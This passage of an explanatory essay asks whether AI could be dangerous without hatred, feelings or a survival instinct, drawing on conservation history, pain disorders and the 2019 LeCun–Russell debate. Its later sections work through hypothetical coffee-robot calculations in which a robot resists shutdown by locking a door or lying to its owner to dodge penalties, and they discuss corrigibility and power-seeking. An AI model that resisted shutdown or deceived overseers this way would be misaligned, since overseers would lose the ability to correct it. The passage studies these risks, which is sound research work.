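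None of these accounts gives the share of deaths due to hostility. They list poaching and conflict as causes of death but don't describe what the killers felt. A poacher might enjoy killing, and a soldier might shoot a gorilla out of fear, for food or for no reason. Scott mentions that armed people killed the mother of one gorilla in Virunga but gives no motive.

People may kill animals for reasons that have little to do with the animals themselves. In July 2007, gunmen in Virunga shot several members of one gorilla family and left the bodies behind. Investigators suspected people in the illegal charcoal trade, who wanted to intimidate the rangers protecting the forest. If the investigators were right, the killers were hostile mainly to the rangers. From what is known, hostility to gorillas was at most a small part of the reason for the gorillas' decline, though nobody can reliably quantify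 it.

### Why people protected gorillas and whales

Mountain gorilla numbers have since grown, but the recovery is far from complete. Senckenberg says the subspecies still counts as "Largely Depleted". The most recent full total is 1,063, which the International Gorilla Conservation Programme (IGCP, 2025) calculated by adding the results of a 2015 census in the Virungas and a 2018 census in and around Bwindi, the other range. Researchers had finished a newer census but not published the results by the start of October 2026, though Xinhua reports that preliminary data show further growth.

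Protection has been hardest on local people. They are not allowed to farm or hunt in the parks, and armed groups have killed many rangers. In return, communities near the gorillas receive a share of what tourists pay to see them, which the Ugandan official says has made people less likely to view gorillas as a threat. But a mayor near Bwindi, quoted in allAfrica's *Mountain Gorilla Population Rises to 1,063 Amid Calls to End Illegal Tracking*, wants residents to get more support. For the national governments, protection has probably been worthwhile, since gorillas bring in much of Uganda's tourist revenue.

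Sympathy partly explains why people protect mountain gorillas, since tourists would hardly pay as much to see a rare beetle. But sympathy did not prevent the decline of the eastern lowland gorilla, a close relative that most visitors could not tell apart from the mountain gorilla. Its numbers have fallen by about 60 per cent in 20 years, to fewer than 7,000, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Wieder mehr Berggorillas* (2026). The comparison is imperfect because eastern lowland gorillas live almost entirely in a region at war. Still, if sympathy were the main thing keeping gorillas alive, it should have helped both. Mountain gorillas also had rangers, foreign money and paying visitors.

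Protection for whales came after most of the damage. In 1982, the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season. Many of its members had little to lose. Britain and the Netherlands had given up Antarctic whaling in the 1960s, when too few whales were left to pay for the fleets, and mineral and vegetable oils had replaced whale oil for most uses. Countries with more to lose were less willing to stop. Norway objected to the moratorium and still hunts whales, while Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. Whale populations have recovered only very partially, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science.

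People also campaigned for whales because they cared about them, and some spent years on it. But sympathy seems to work best when acting on it requires little sacrifice, and the campaign might well have failed if every household had still needed whale oil for its lamps.

Wealth can make it easier to protect other species, since rich people can pay for parks and do not need to hunt for food. But wealth also increases demand for meat, which increases the number of animals killed and the land used to feed them. Most people who eat meat would say they oppose cruelty to animals, yet the number slaughtered keeps rising. Protecting a thousand gorillas requires changes from people in a few districts of central Africa, whereas giving up meat would require billions of people to change what they eat every day.

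Meat grown from cells may eventually show how much the harm people do to animals depends on a lack of substitutes. *Uncoupling Meat From Animal Slaughter and Its Impacts on Human-Animal Relationships* cites a forecast that such meat could free up to 99 per cent of the land now used to produce meat. If it became as cheap and as good as ordinary meat, and slaughter then fell sharply, this would support the view that people never wanted to harm the animals. The forecast assumes a very large scale of production that nobody has yet achieved.

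### What the human record implies for AI

Most of the harm people have done to whales, forests and farm animals came from wanting food, money or land and caring too little about the animals to stop. Great harm therefore does not require hatred, and AI would not be safe just because it hated no one.

The harm people do to other species doesn't show that AI could be dangerous without any drives. People want food because they get hungry, and warm clothes because they feel cold. A rancher may never eat his own beef, but he sells it to people who enjoy the taste. If nobody had appetites, nobody would clear the Amazon for cattle. A defender of Zador and LeCun could accept every figure about whales and chickens and reply that the evidence supports their view, because appetites came from natural selection and machines have none.

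One answer is that whoever does the damage need not have the appetite that motivates it. A man who bulldozes forest to make room for cattle may be a vegetarian, and a machine that replaced him would clear the forest just as well without ever being hungry. AI with no drives of its own could therefore do a great deal of harm to other species by helping people get what they want. It could harm people in the same way if one group used it against another. But this doesn't show that an AI would turn against the people it works for, because human appetites still motivate the harm in all these cases.

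Even if biological drives are necessary for people to harm other species, culture also affects how much harm they do. Cardini rejects the view, held by some scholars, that the ice-age extinctions are evidence that humans are destructive by nature, though he accepts for the sake of argument that humans caused them. He points out that there are no genes for destroying the environment and that culture can change much faster than genes can. For example, the whalers of 1950 had the same biological drives as the people who campaigned against whaling a generation later.

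To argue from the human record that AI itself is a threat, someone would have to show that a goal can drive a machine as appetite drives humans. A system without hunger or fear would need other reasons to acquire land, energy or materials on a scale that conflicts with what people need. It would also have to keep acquiring them when people objected, with nothing to restrain it as sympathy and expense restrain humans. Russell tries to establish the first condition by arguing that almost any goal gives a machine reason to gather resources. The history of humans and other animals cannot confirm his argument, because every species in that history has appetites.

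## Whether a system must feel pain to be dangerous

Hunger makes animals compete for food, and pain makes them protect themselves. Nobody has shown that a machine feels either. Whether a machine that feels no pain could still have a reason to fight depends on what pain does.

When a dog steps on broken glass, the pain signals that its paw is damaged, interrupts its run, and may teach it to keep off that path. The pain also makes the injury matter to the dog, whereas a puncture does not matter to a car. These effects usually occur together, so it is hard to see which of them depend on feeling, but a few rare conditions separate them.

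### People born without pain

*Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients with PRDM12 congenital insensitivity to pain* (Zhang, Sharif et al., 2016) describes five adults born without a normal sense of pain. Three had bitten off the tip of their tongue as children, and three had broken arms or legs. All five had lost the ends of fingers or toes after small injuries became infected, and one man had lost a leg below the knee. According to *A novel SCN9A splicing mutation in a compound heterozygous girl*, accumulated injuries help shorten such children's lives.

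The five adults had normal intelligence and felt the full range of emotions, including painful ones. Four of them came from one family, so other patients may differ. Zhang and colleagues recommend that patients or their parents check the hands, feet and joints for injuries every day, which partly makes up for the lack of physical pain.

People can also learn to avoid injury without feeling pain. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* describes a British girl who bit her fingers while teething and showed no distress at the wounds. She had stopped by the age of five because adults had taught her and reasoned with her. People cannot reason with dogs, and *SCN9A variant in a family of mixed breed dogs with congenital insensitivity to pain* describes two dogs that had a similar condition and suffered fractures and burns.

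People who feel no pain can still want things. One boy who felt no pain performed street theatre by putting knives through his arms and walking on burning coals. He died before his fourteenth birthday after jumping off a roof. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) describes a woman in Scotland who often noticed a burn only when she smelled her own flesh. At 66 she was active, optimistic and married with two grown-up children. She scored zero on an anxiety questionnaire and said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident. Her calm may come from her unusually high levels of anandamide, a substance that affects fear as well as pain, rather than from the lack of pain itself.

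People can have goals, plan and learn to avoid harm without ever having felt physical pain. But all of these people had other feelings, such as hunger and affection, and one of those may have motivated them. Their cases don't show whether something with no feelings at all would pursue anything.

### People who feel pain and do not mind it

In pain asymbolia, people say that something hurts, often intensely, but it does not distress them and they do nothing to make it stop. Doctors first described the condition in 1928 and have reported only about 30 cases since, according to *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain*. In *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation*, Gerrans (2024) describes a study of six patients who did not pull away from painful stimuli anywhere on the body. Five of them also ignored verbal threats. They seemed unable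 to learn to protect themselves and did not appear worried by this.

These patients still received the signal of damage, but it no longer interrupted what they were doing or taught them anything, apparently because the damage no longer mattered to them. The usual explanation, which *Pain Perception and Modulation* repeats, is that they detect harm without finding it unpleasant. The philosopher Colin Klein suggests instead that the pain does not feel like their own. On either account, detecting damage is not enough to make a person avoid it.

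After lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the front of the brain, some people with chronic pain reported that the pain was as intense as before but no longer troubled them. Yet their automatic reactions to painful stimuli remained and were often stronger than normal. Gerrans cites this as evidence that people can avoid harm without distress, which is true at least of simple avoidance.

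The evidence on asymbolia is thin, and researchers know even less about which parts of the brain are involved. Many attribute it to damage to the insula, a region deep inside the brain, but Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2015), in *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, noted that nobody had replicated the original finding. Their patient, Roger, still found pain unpleasant after losing 90 per cent of his insula and almost all of two other regions that many researchers link to the unpleasantness of pain. He pulled his hand out of freezing water after 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men, and in three of four trials he gave the pain the highest possible rating.

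### What happens in a machine after a low reward

A reinforcement-learning system also learns to avoid things. If a program chooses between two routes for a delivery van and gets a higher reward when the van arrives sooner, it learns to avoid the slower route.

1. The program stores an estimate of the reward for each route, 10 for the motorway and 8 for the back road. It picks the motorway.
2. The van gets stuck in traffic, and the scoring rule gives a reward of 2.
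3. The program subtracts its estimate from the reward: 2 − 10 = −8.
4. It moves the estimate part of the way towards the result. If the part is one half, the new estimate is 10 + ½ × (−8) = 6.
5. The next morning, the back road has the higher estimate, so the program picks it.

The general rule is:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward − old estimate)

The learning rate is the fraction in step 4. Many programs also try a lower-rated option now and then, in case it has improved. Large systems such as language models use a similar principle without keeping a list of options. Their training adjusts billions of internal numbers so that responses with below-average scores become less likely.

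A low reward therefore teaches avoidance, as pain does. Unlike pain, it does not interrupt anything, because the van is already late when the reward arrives. Developers usually finish this kind of training before they release a language model, so the model may go on avoiding something for years without further reward.

None of the five steps requires a feeling. A shopkeeper could use the same rule to order fewer umbrellas after a dry month, and his sums would come out the same whether or not he was disappointed. The size of the reward doesn't indicate misery or delight either. If a programmer added 100 to every reward and every starting estimate, the van would take the same routes, although the bad morning would now score 102.

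When an animal gets less reward than it expected, certain brain cells that release dopamine fire less, and researchers have found that their activity closely resembles the subtraction in step 3. If animals feel disappointed when this happens, a machine that does the same calculation might feel something too. But brains also learn many things, such as how to balance on a bicycle, without any noticeable feeling. We can't tell from the resemblance which part of an animal's disappointment comes from the calculation and which from the rest of its brain and body.

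Experiments have not settled whether language models feel pain. In *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel describes one group's report of a "pain axis", a pattern of internal activity that models supposedly acted to relieve. Others then found alternative explanations for the apparent relief-seeking. Hoel also mentions a method that combines many theories to estimate the probability that an AI is conscious. Its estimates range from 1 to 80 per cent, depending on the assumptions. Low rewards change a system's behaviour, but nobody yet knows whether they also make it feel anything.

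### The argument that caring needs a body

The best argument that a machine would need feelings to be dangerous starts with what a body needs to survive. An animal stays alive only by keeping its temperature, blood sugar and much else within narrow limits, a process biologists call homeostasis. Some states of the world are therefore good or bad for the animal itself, and on this view feelings are how it experiences the difference. A computer running a language model is not damaged when the model gives a wrong answer or repaired when it gives a right one. The argument concludes that nothing is at stake for the machine, so any goal it pursues is really somebody else's.

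The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio took this position in 2019. They observed that AI researchers define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and asked whose goals those were. They proposed building robots with soft, vulnerable bodies that would have to keep themselves within safe limits. They hoped such machines would come to care about what they did. In effect, Man and Damasio want machines to have a concern for their own survival, which Zador and LeCun are glad machines lack.

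Damasio's work with brain-damaged patients offers some support for the idea that people need feelings to turn intelligence into sensible action. One patient, known as Elliot, kept his intelligence after surgery for a brain tumour but lost much of his emotional life. He could still list his options but could no longer choose sensibly among them, and he lost his job, his savings and his marriage. If people do need feelings to act sensibly, perhaps machines do too.

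Anil Seth, another neuroscientist, also connects feeling with life. He argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive, so better software alone will not produce it. But he also says that intelligence and consciousness can exist without each other. If he is right, a machine could be very capable and feel nothing, which leaves open how dangerous it would be.

### Harm from a system that only steers

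A chess engine is a good test of whether a system must care about an outcome to pursue it. The engine examines sequences of possible moves and replies, scores the positions they lead to, and picks the move that gives it the best score if its opponent plays well. If the opponent blocks one attack, it looks for another. A human opponent can predict that the engine will defend its king without believing that it cares about the king, and her chances are the same whether or not it wants to win.

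For the same reason, Elliot's case is weaker evidence than it looks. Human brains evolved to use feelings when weighing options, so a person who loses them has lost something the rest of the brain relies on. The engine weighs its options with numbers, and no part of it relies on feelings.

Still, a chess engine threatens only the other player's pieces. It doesn't try to stop the player from leaving the room or switching it off. A defender of Man and Damasio could say that the engine pursues checkmate because programmers gave it that goal, and that only a system with a stake of its own would pursue anything beyond the task it was given.

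Today's AI agents make this defence harder. Judging by OpenAI's figures, they can already do many short research tasks, and nobody can list the possible moves in such a task beforehand. Either the agents feel nothing, which would mean that feeling is not necessary for pursuing a goal flexibly through many steps, or they feel something, which would mean that feeling does not require a living body. In either case, one premise of the argument from the body is false.

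The remaining claim, that the agents' goals come from people, offers limited reassurance, because people may specify a goal badly or a system may learn a slightly different one in training. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) list both among the ways a system could become dangerous without consciousness or hostility, along with deliberate misuse and careless deployment. They think asking what a system can do, what it is allowed to do and who could stop it is more useful than asking whether it will hate anyone. They also caution that a capable AI need not seek power, and that evidence of serious harm is not yet evidence of human extinction.

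### Harm without any mind at all

Cyanobacteria are microbes that live by photosynthesis and give off oxygen as waste. Around 2.4 billion years ago, oxygen from their ancestors began to build up in the air, poisoning much of the life that had evolved without it. Nobody knows how many kinds of microbe died out, because they left few fossils, but the survivors had to tolerate oxygen or live where it did not reach. Researchers including the evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry use this example in a paper on AI, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*. They conclude that a system can dominate others without malice if it spreads well and the others cannot cope with the effects.

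Cyanobacteria are a clear case of enormous harm with no feeling, goal or plan behind it, but they are a poor model of an AI that takes control from people. The bacteria did not respond to anything their victims did. The change also took many millions of years, and no victim could understand what was happening or try to stop it. An AI that people were trying to stop would have to anticipate their actions and find ways around them, and the example of cyanobacteria does not show that something without feelings could do that.

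The rabies virus, another of the researchers' examples, comes a little closer. It changes the behaviour of infected mammals in ways that help it spread, so something without a mind can exploit an animal that has one. But its methods come only from natural selection, and it cannot plan a way around people vaccinating their dogs. The chess engine is a better example of harm that adapts to resistance within a single contest, although it harms only chess pieces.

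### Whether a system without feelings would be safer

An AI could be dangerous without feelings, but feelings might still make it more or less dangerous. Much human violence comes from anger, fear or wounded pride. A system with none of these would not take revenge on a cruel user or lash out in panic.

However, people also control one another through feelings. A burglar may leave a house alone because he is afraid of prison. The asymbolia patients who ignored threats show that a threat of pain can do little to deter someone who doesn't mind pain. Nobody could frighten an unfeeling machine with suffering. It might still respond to the prospect of failing at its task, but anyone using that to deter it would have to know what it was trying to achieve.

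#### Empathy and psychopathy

Empathy is probably the most important restraint an unfeeling system would lack. Psychologists distinguish sharing someone's feeling (affective empathy) from knowing what the feeling is (cognitive empathy), which a torturer may have plenty of.

Studies suggest that concern for others does not simply depend on one's own experience of pain. *Walking a fine line* reports that when people born without pain saw others in pain, much the same brain regions responded as in everyone else. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* notes that these people also used extra regions at the front of the brain, so they may have been working out what the others felt. In its own experiment, people whose pain was dulled by hypnosis responded less to the pain of others. *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain*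 describes a different result. Researchers used a fake painkilling gel to dull pain in the right hands of 45 people, who felt no less empathy for pictures of injured right hands than of left ones. The treatments differed, and the gel affected only one hand, so the two results may be compatible.

Psychopathy is a personality pattern that includes a lack of remorse, little concern for others and antisocial behaviour. People with strong psychopathic traits can often tell what someone is feeling, but they react less than most people to signs of distress. By commonly cited estimates, they make up about 1 per cent of adults and 15 to 25 per cent of male prisoners in North America. This difference suggests that empathy restrains people, though the figures exaggerate the effect because the standard checklist for psychopathy counts past crimes among the symptoms.

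The deficit may also be only partial. In 2013, Harma Meffert, Christian Keysers and colleagues scanned the brains of offenders with psychopathy while they watched films of one person's hand hurting or caressing another's. The offenders' brains responded less than those of other men. When the researchers asked the offenders to try to feel what the people in the films felt, the difference became much smaller. They seem to have been able to empathise, but did not do so unprompted.

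Some people call AI psychopathic, and the comparison is partly right. A language model may recognise that a user is lonely without feeling any sympathy, and a system with harmful goals could use that knowledge to manipulate him. But human psychopaths get bored and angry, and they enjoy money, status and excitement. They are dangerous because they have ordinary human wants and less to hold them back. An AI with no feelings would have neither that restraint nor those wants, so it would be dangerous only if it had goals that led it to act in similarly harmful ways.

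#### Hinton's maternal instincts

In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton told a conference that companies should build a "maternal instinct" into their AI models to replace the missing restraint, as Rogelberg (2025) reported in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models with 'maternal instincts'*. According to Fortune, he expects superintelligent AI to want to survive and to gain more control, at which point people will no longer be able to keep it in check and will have to depend on its sympathy. He knows of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, "a mother being controlled by her baby", as quoted in Futurism's *Mommy Issues*.

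Hinton also responds to the worry that a very clever AI would remove its maternal instinct. He argues that most AIs with this instinct would want to keep it because they would not want people to die. This is sound as far as it goes, since someone who cares about a child has a reason not to take a pill that would end the caring. But the argument also applies to an AI with a faulty version of the instinct. If the AI cared about keeping people safe but very little about their freedom, it would have the same reason to stop anyone from correcting it.

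The comparison with mothers has other weaknesses. A baby can get its mother out of bed at night, but even a good mother makes nearly all the important decisions, such as where the family lives. She can hand those decisions over later because the baby grows up, whereas people would not grow up to be the equals of a superintelligent AI. A mother may also put her own child ahead of everyone else's, so it would matter a lot whom the AI regarded as its children.

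It is also unclear how to build motherly love into an AI. Mothers' attachment to their babies evolved over millions of years and involves hormones and brain circuits that no AI has. Hoel, responding to an older proposal to do this, objects that engineering a conscious feeling would require an agreed theory of consciousness, which nobody has. He adds that even in humans, feelings do not reliably produce the behaviour that evolution selected them for.

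His objection is strongest if Hinton means that the AI must actually feel love, but Hinton may not need to claim that much. People would be safe from an AI that reliably protected them and let them make their own choices, whether or not it felt anything. Developers would then face the familiar problem of giving a system the right goal, and calling the goal maternal does not make this easier.

#### The case for AI that feels nothing

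Hoel argues that AI would be safer if people could prove that it was not conscious. He proposes designs he calls "qualiaphobic", which give theories of consciousness as little as possible to apply to. He models these designs on a lookup table, which pairs every possible input with a stored answer. Such a table does so little internally that it would count as conscious under hardly any theory. Engineers could make existing systems more like lookup tables, for instance by training a simpler network to imitate a complex one or by replacing some calculations with stored results.

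The argument for safety depends on what the AI believes about itself. Most people think consciousness is a large part of what makes a being matter morally. An AI that thought it was conscious might conclude that its own welfare counted, and perhaps that the welfare of millions of its copies counted for more than humanity's. Under some moral theories, it could then justify replacing people, and it might do so because it took morality seriously. An AI with good reason to believe it was not conscious could not argue this way, complain of mistreatment, or claim that shutting it down would wrong it.

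Hoel thinks that just training a model to say it feels nothing would not be enough. The model might not believe it, and the training could encourage deception or change its other opinions. In one experiment he cites, changing whether language models attributed consciousness to themselves also affected what they said about consciousness in animals. He wants models to believe they feel nothing because they know how engineers built them and find the reasons convincing. Nobody has built a frontier model this way and tested whether it behaves better, so the benefits are a prediction.

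Hoel wants the new designs to preserve a model's original behaviour, or come close to it, so that they remain useful. But a redesigned model that gives the same answers as before is as dangerous as before. Removing consciousness would make people safer only if it also changed what the model did, and on Hoel's account most of that change would have to come from the model's beliefs about itself.

Even an AI that believed only humans and animals are conscious might do nothing to protect them. Most people believe that pigs can suffer, but judging by the slaughter figures, that belief does little to restrain them. To be safe, the AI would also need to care about conscious beings, or at least have the goal of protecting them. Designing an AI to lack consciousness does not give it that goal.

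Hoel acknowledges that other dangers would remain, including deception, misuse by people, and an AI that resists shutdown because it thinks it is serving the greater good. But an AI might also resist for the purely practical reason that it cannot finish its task once it is off, even if it agrees that its shutdown would harm nobody.

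## Self-preservation without a survival instinct

Russell argued with LeCun and Zador about this practical reason for resisting shutdown in September 2019, when LeCun shared their article on Facebook. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the discussion, which several other AI researchers joined.

### The 2019 exchange

Zador and LeCun argued in Scientific American that machines have no survival instinct because they never evolved. They gave Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids robots from harming people, as an example of the kind of rule people might set for machines.

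A commenter named Elliot Olds replied that people who worry about AI do not assume it has a survival instinct. He wrote that a generally intelligent AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown because shutdown would interfere with that goal.

Russell gave a simpler example, in which a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. However small the chance of being switched off, the robot's best plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button. Russell stressed that the robot has no hatred, no desire for power and no built-in survival instinct.

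LeCun gave five replies.

1. The robot's reason to protect itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee, and people can then turn it off.
2. Nobody would be stupid enough to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.
3. Competent designers would include a way to add new terms to the objective when the machine misbehaved, much as education and laws shape what people aim for.
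4. Physics limits even a superintelligent machine, and people could attack it physically. A virus is far less intelligent than a person but can still kill one.
5. A second machine, built only to neutralise the first, would win every time if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones.

He compared the worry to a warning that cars without brakes will kill people. The warning is true, but he saw no reason anyone would leave out the brakes.

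Zador questioned whether attacking people was the best way for a robot to stay on. A robot that was not all-powerful would have to expect retaliation, perhaps from other robots built to protect humans. An all-powerful robot would have endless other options, such as putting a force field around its off switch. He compared the killer robot to someone who is asked for two numbers that add up to 4 and picks 642 and −638, a correct answer that hardly anyone would choose.

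Russell answered that Zador had changed the problem. In Russell's original example, disabling the person was the best plan, although nobody had given the robot any emotions. He added that he also wanted to avoid a robot nobody could ever switch off. This is a good answer to the force field, because people who need to correct a faulty machine can't do so whether it attacks them or just shuts them out.

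Russell also called the idea of protective robots "frankly terrifying". Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, summed up both sides' arguments and took Russell to mean that such robots would carry weapons and might have faulty objectives of their own. LeCun replied that the robots would be more like police, with authority only over other machines. LeCun's claim that specialised machines always win is too strong. A chess engine still beats a language model at chess, but general-purpose models have overtaken specialised software at many language tasks.

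Much of the remaining argument was about whether people would give powerful machines bad objectives. Russell said they already did, and mentioned social media systems that maximised clicks. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell thought this proved his point, since Facebook had used the wrong objective on a system that reached billions of people before changing it. The episode also supports LeCun, because engineers noticed the damage and fixed it. But Russell was worried about machines that could stop engineers from making such a fix, which Facebook's software could not do.

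LeCun doubted that such machines were close. He wrote that essentially no AI system was autonomous and that nobody had a good design for one that could find new strategies in the real world. That was a fair description in 2019, but it is outdated now that agents plan and carry out tasks that take people hours.

Bengio thought the two sides might differ mainly over how much risk to accept. He suggested that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. If failure killed everyone, a 0.1 per cent chance of it would mean about eight million expected deaths.

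### The coffee robot in numbers

LeCun also claimed that instrumental goals are much weaker than hardwired ones, again citing orangutans' lack of interest in dominance as evidence. But the strength of an instrumental goal depends on how much it helps achieve the final goal. A version of the coffee robot example illustrates this, using invented numbers and a robot that locks the kitchen door instead of attacking anyone.

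The robot earns 1 if it delivers the coffee and 0 if it doesn't. If it stays on, it succeeds with probability q = 0.99. The chance that somebody will switch it off first is p = 0.05. Locking the door prevents this but costs the robot c = 0.01, perhaps because it takes time. Its expected reward is then:

leaving the switch alone: (1 − p)q = 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.9405

preventing shutdown: q − c = 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98

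A robot that picks the plan with the higher number locks the door, although nothing in the calculation represents a wish to survive. Locking the door gives the higher number whenever pq is greater than c, which with these figures means whenever the chance of shutdown is above about 1 per cent. In Russell's version, pressing the button has no drawback, so he could say that any chance of shutdown was enough reason to press it.

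Zador's point about retaliation fits into the same calculation. Suppose that locking the door carries a risk r that people will break in and end the task. Prevention is then worth (1 − r)q − c, and it pays only if:

q(p − r) > c

If r is 0.06, preventing shutdown yields 0.94 × 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.9206, which is less than 0.9405, so the robot leaves the door open. With these figures, any retaliation risk above about 4 per cent is enough to deter it. Zador was therefore right that the threat of retaliation can restrain a machine, and the machine doesn't need to feel fear for this to work.

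But the threat works only if people can carry it out. In a reply to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that states deter one another because each can do the others serious damage. They doubt that people could deter an AI far more powerful than they are. If they are right, r in the example would be close to zero for such an AI. It would also be low for a weaker robot that could interfere without anyone noticing.

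Cappelen and colleagues add that AIs may face hostile conditions, where people constantly destroy them and replace them with better models. That would raise p, the chance of shutdown. If p were 90 per cent, leaving the switch alone would be worth only 0.099 to the robot, and it would do better to lock the door even if the risk of retaliation were 88 per cent.

LeCun is also right about the delivered coffee. Once the cup is on the table, the robot gains nothing by staying on and would not give up anything to do so. But a machine with a long job has more reason to resist shutdown than one with a short job, even if it cares no more about each cup. Suppose the risk of retaliation is 4.5 per cent, just below the risk of shutdown. For a single cup, the robot gains 0.99 × 0.005, or about 0.005, by locking the door, which is less than the 0.01 it gives up by doing so. If it still has 100 cups to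 fetch and shutdown would lose them all, the gain is about 0.5, and it locks the door.

### Penalties, conditions and uncertain goals

LeCun's main answer was that designers would add safeguards to the objective. The table shows how several possible rules would change the coffee robot's expected reward, assuming the original figures and no retaliation.

| Rule | Leave the switch alone | Prevent shutdown |
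|---|---|---|
| Only coffee counts | 0.9405 | 0.98 |
| Locking the door costs an extra 0.5 | 0.9405 | 0.48 |
| The same penalty, but the robot tricks the person into leaving | 0.9405 | 0.97 |
| The robot earns 0.9 if someone switches it off | 0.9855 | 0.98 |
| Attempts that end in shutdown do not count | 0.99 | 0.98 |

#### Penalties

In the simple case, any penalty above 0.0395 for interference makes locking the door a bad plan, so LeCun was right that one extra term could fix the robot Russell described.

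It is hard to decide what counts as interference. Suppose the designers penalise locking doors and disabling switches but do not think of lies. The robot could tell its owner that the dog has escaped. If this lie loses it 0.02, it can still expect 0.97, more than it gets by leaving the switch alone. The penalty then leads the robot to replace an obvious form of interference with one that is harder to notice. Raising the penalty from 0.5 to 500 would not help, because it does not apply to lying.

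A penalty that applies only some of the time is easier to fix than one that omits a form of interference altogether, because the designers can make up for unreliable detection by increasing the penalty. If they catch one locked door in ten, a penalty of 0.5 averages 0.05 per locked door, which is still enough to deter the robot. Increasing the penalty does not deter a form of interference that it doesn't cover.

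A rule against interfering with shutdown would be too broad if it covered anything that makes shutdown less likely. A robot that works quickly and spills nothing also makes its owner less likely to switch it off, so the rule would penalize the robot for doing its job well.

#### Rewards for shutdown

Designers could instead reward the robot when someone switches it off. With the figures above, any reward between 0.79 and 0.99 would work. The robot would still lock the door if the reward were lower, and would do better by getting itself switched off than by fetching coffee if it were higher. This range exists only because locking the door carries a penalty. Without that penalty, the reward would have to be exactly 0.99, and designers would have to adjust it whenever the robot's chance of success changed.

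The AI safety researcher Nate Soares and colleagues studied rules of this kind in *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper. They wanted a system that would neither prevent nor provoke its own shutdown, and would pass this behaviour on to any new systems it built. None of the rules they examined met all their requirements.

#### Conditional and time-limited goals

The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues in an essay for Human Progress that the whole problem comes from imagining machines with goals like ours. An animal's goals stay with it wherever it goes, and nearly all of them depend on its staying alive, whereas a chess program's goal applies to one game. He observes that a chess program can't checkmate anyone if it is unplugged, yet none resists being switched off when it is about to win. He wants all AI goals to be conditional and limited in time, so that a system pursues its task only while it is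 running and always subject to further instructions. He also suggests a clause that sets the system's reward to zero if it ever resists shutdown.

Russell's example depends on the assumption that the robot counts a switched-off future as a failure, which Boudry rejects. If attempts that end in shutdown are not counted, as in the last row of the table, the robot succeeds in 99 per cent of the rest, and locking the door is only a disadvantage.

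The condition matters much more here than the time limit. Russell's robot already has a limited task, fetching one cup of coffee, and it still has reason to interfere until it finishes. A time limit mainly reduces how much the robot stands to lose. The clause about resistance is a penalty, so it also depends on someone defining resistance completely.

Conditions can have side effects too. A robot that has just dropped the cup would have reason to get itself switched off, because then the failure would not count. Such a robot is much less alarming than one that can't be stopped, but it could look more reliable than it is.

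The chess program is weaker evidence than Boudry suggests. It does nothing about its off switch because its only actions are chess moves, and none of them affects the power supply. An agent that can send messages and run commands on its computer may be able to affect its power supply. It could still be indifferent to shutdown, but for a different reason.

Boudry writes of goals that people "encode" in AI systems, and a programmer could write a condition into the coffee robot's code. Developers can train a language model, which has no such line of code, to accept shutdown, but they can't simply look inside it to check whether it learned the rule they intended or a narrower one that happened to fit the examples.

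#### Machines that are unsure of their goals

Russell proposes that we stop giving machines fixed objectives. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), he and three colleagues describe a robot that tries to do what a person wants but isn't certain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait, giving the person a chance to switch it off.

Suppose the robot could rearrange the kitchen, and estimates that the change is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1 to the owner. The expected value of going ahead without asking is 0. If the robot waits, and the owner allows the change only when it is a good one, the expected value is 0.5. The robot therefore has a reason to keep the switch working, since it can use the owner's decision to learn whether the change is good.

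This reason weakens as the robot becomes more confident. If it is 95 per cent sure that the change is good, acting without asking is worth 0.9. Asking first is worth 0.95 if the owner never makes mistakes, but only 0.85 if the owner is wrong one time in ten, in which case the robot does better by not asking. The approach is safest with a robot that is uncertain about its own judgement, and designers would have to keep it uncertain as it learned more.

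### From one robot to almost any goal

Russell's example concerns one robot with one goal, but the general claim is older. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves and gather resources unless their designers counteracted this. He called these tendencies drives, but he meant that they would follow from pursuing a goal, not that they would be built in like hunger. In 2012, Bostrom gave what has become the standard statement of instrumental convergence. He argued that some things would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

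Survival is the most obvious candidate, and another is keeping one's present goals. A robot whose only aim is to fetch coffee has reason to stop engineers from giving it the goal of fetching tea, because it would then fetch less coffee. If LeCun is right in his third reply that designers must be able to change a machine's objective, they also need a machine that will let them.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. An agent that has given up a goal no longer has it, so it is not failing to pursue any of its goals. This seems right about an agent that simply changes its mind. But when the coffee robot sees the engineers coming, it still has its old goal, and stopping them is a way to achieve it.

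#### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to give the claim a mathematical basis in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They asked what the best plan would be for most possible goals, since we may not know in advance which goal a machine will have.

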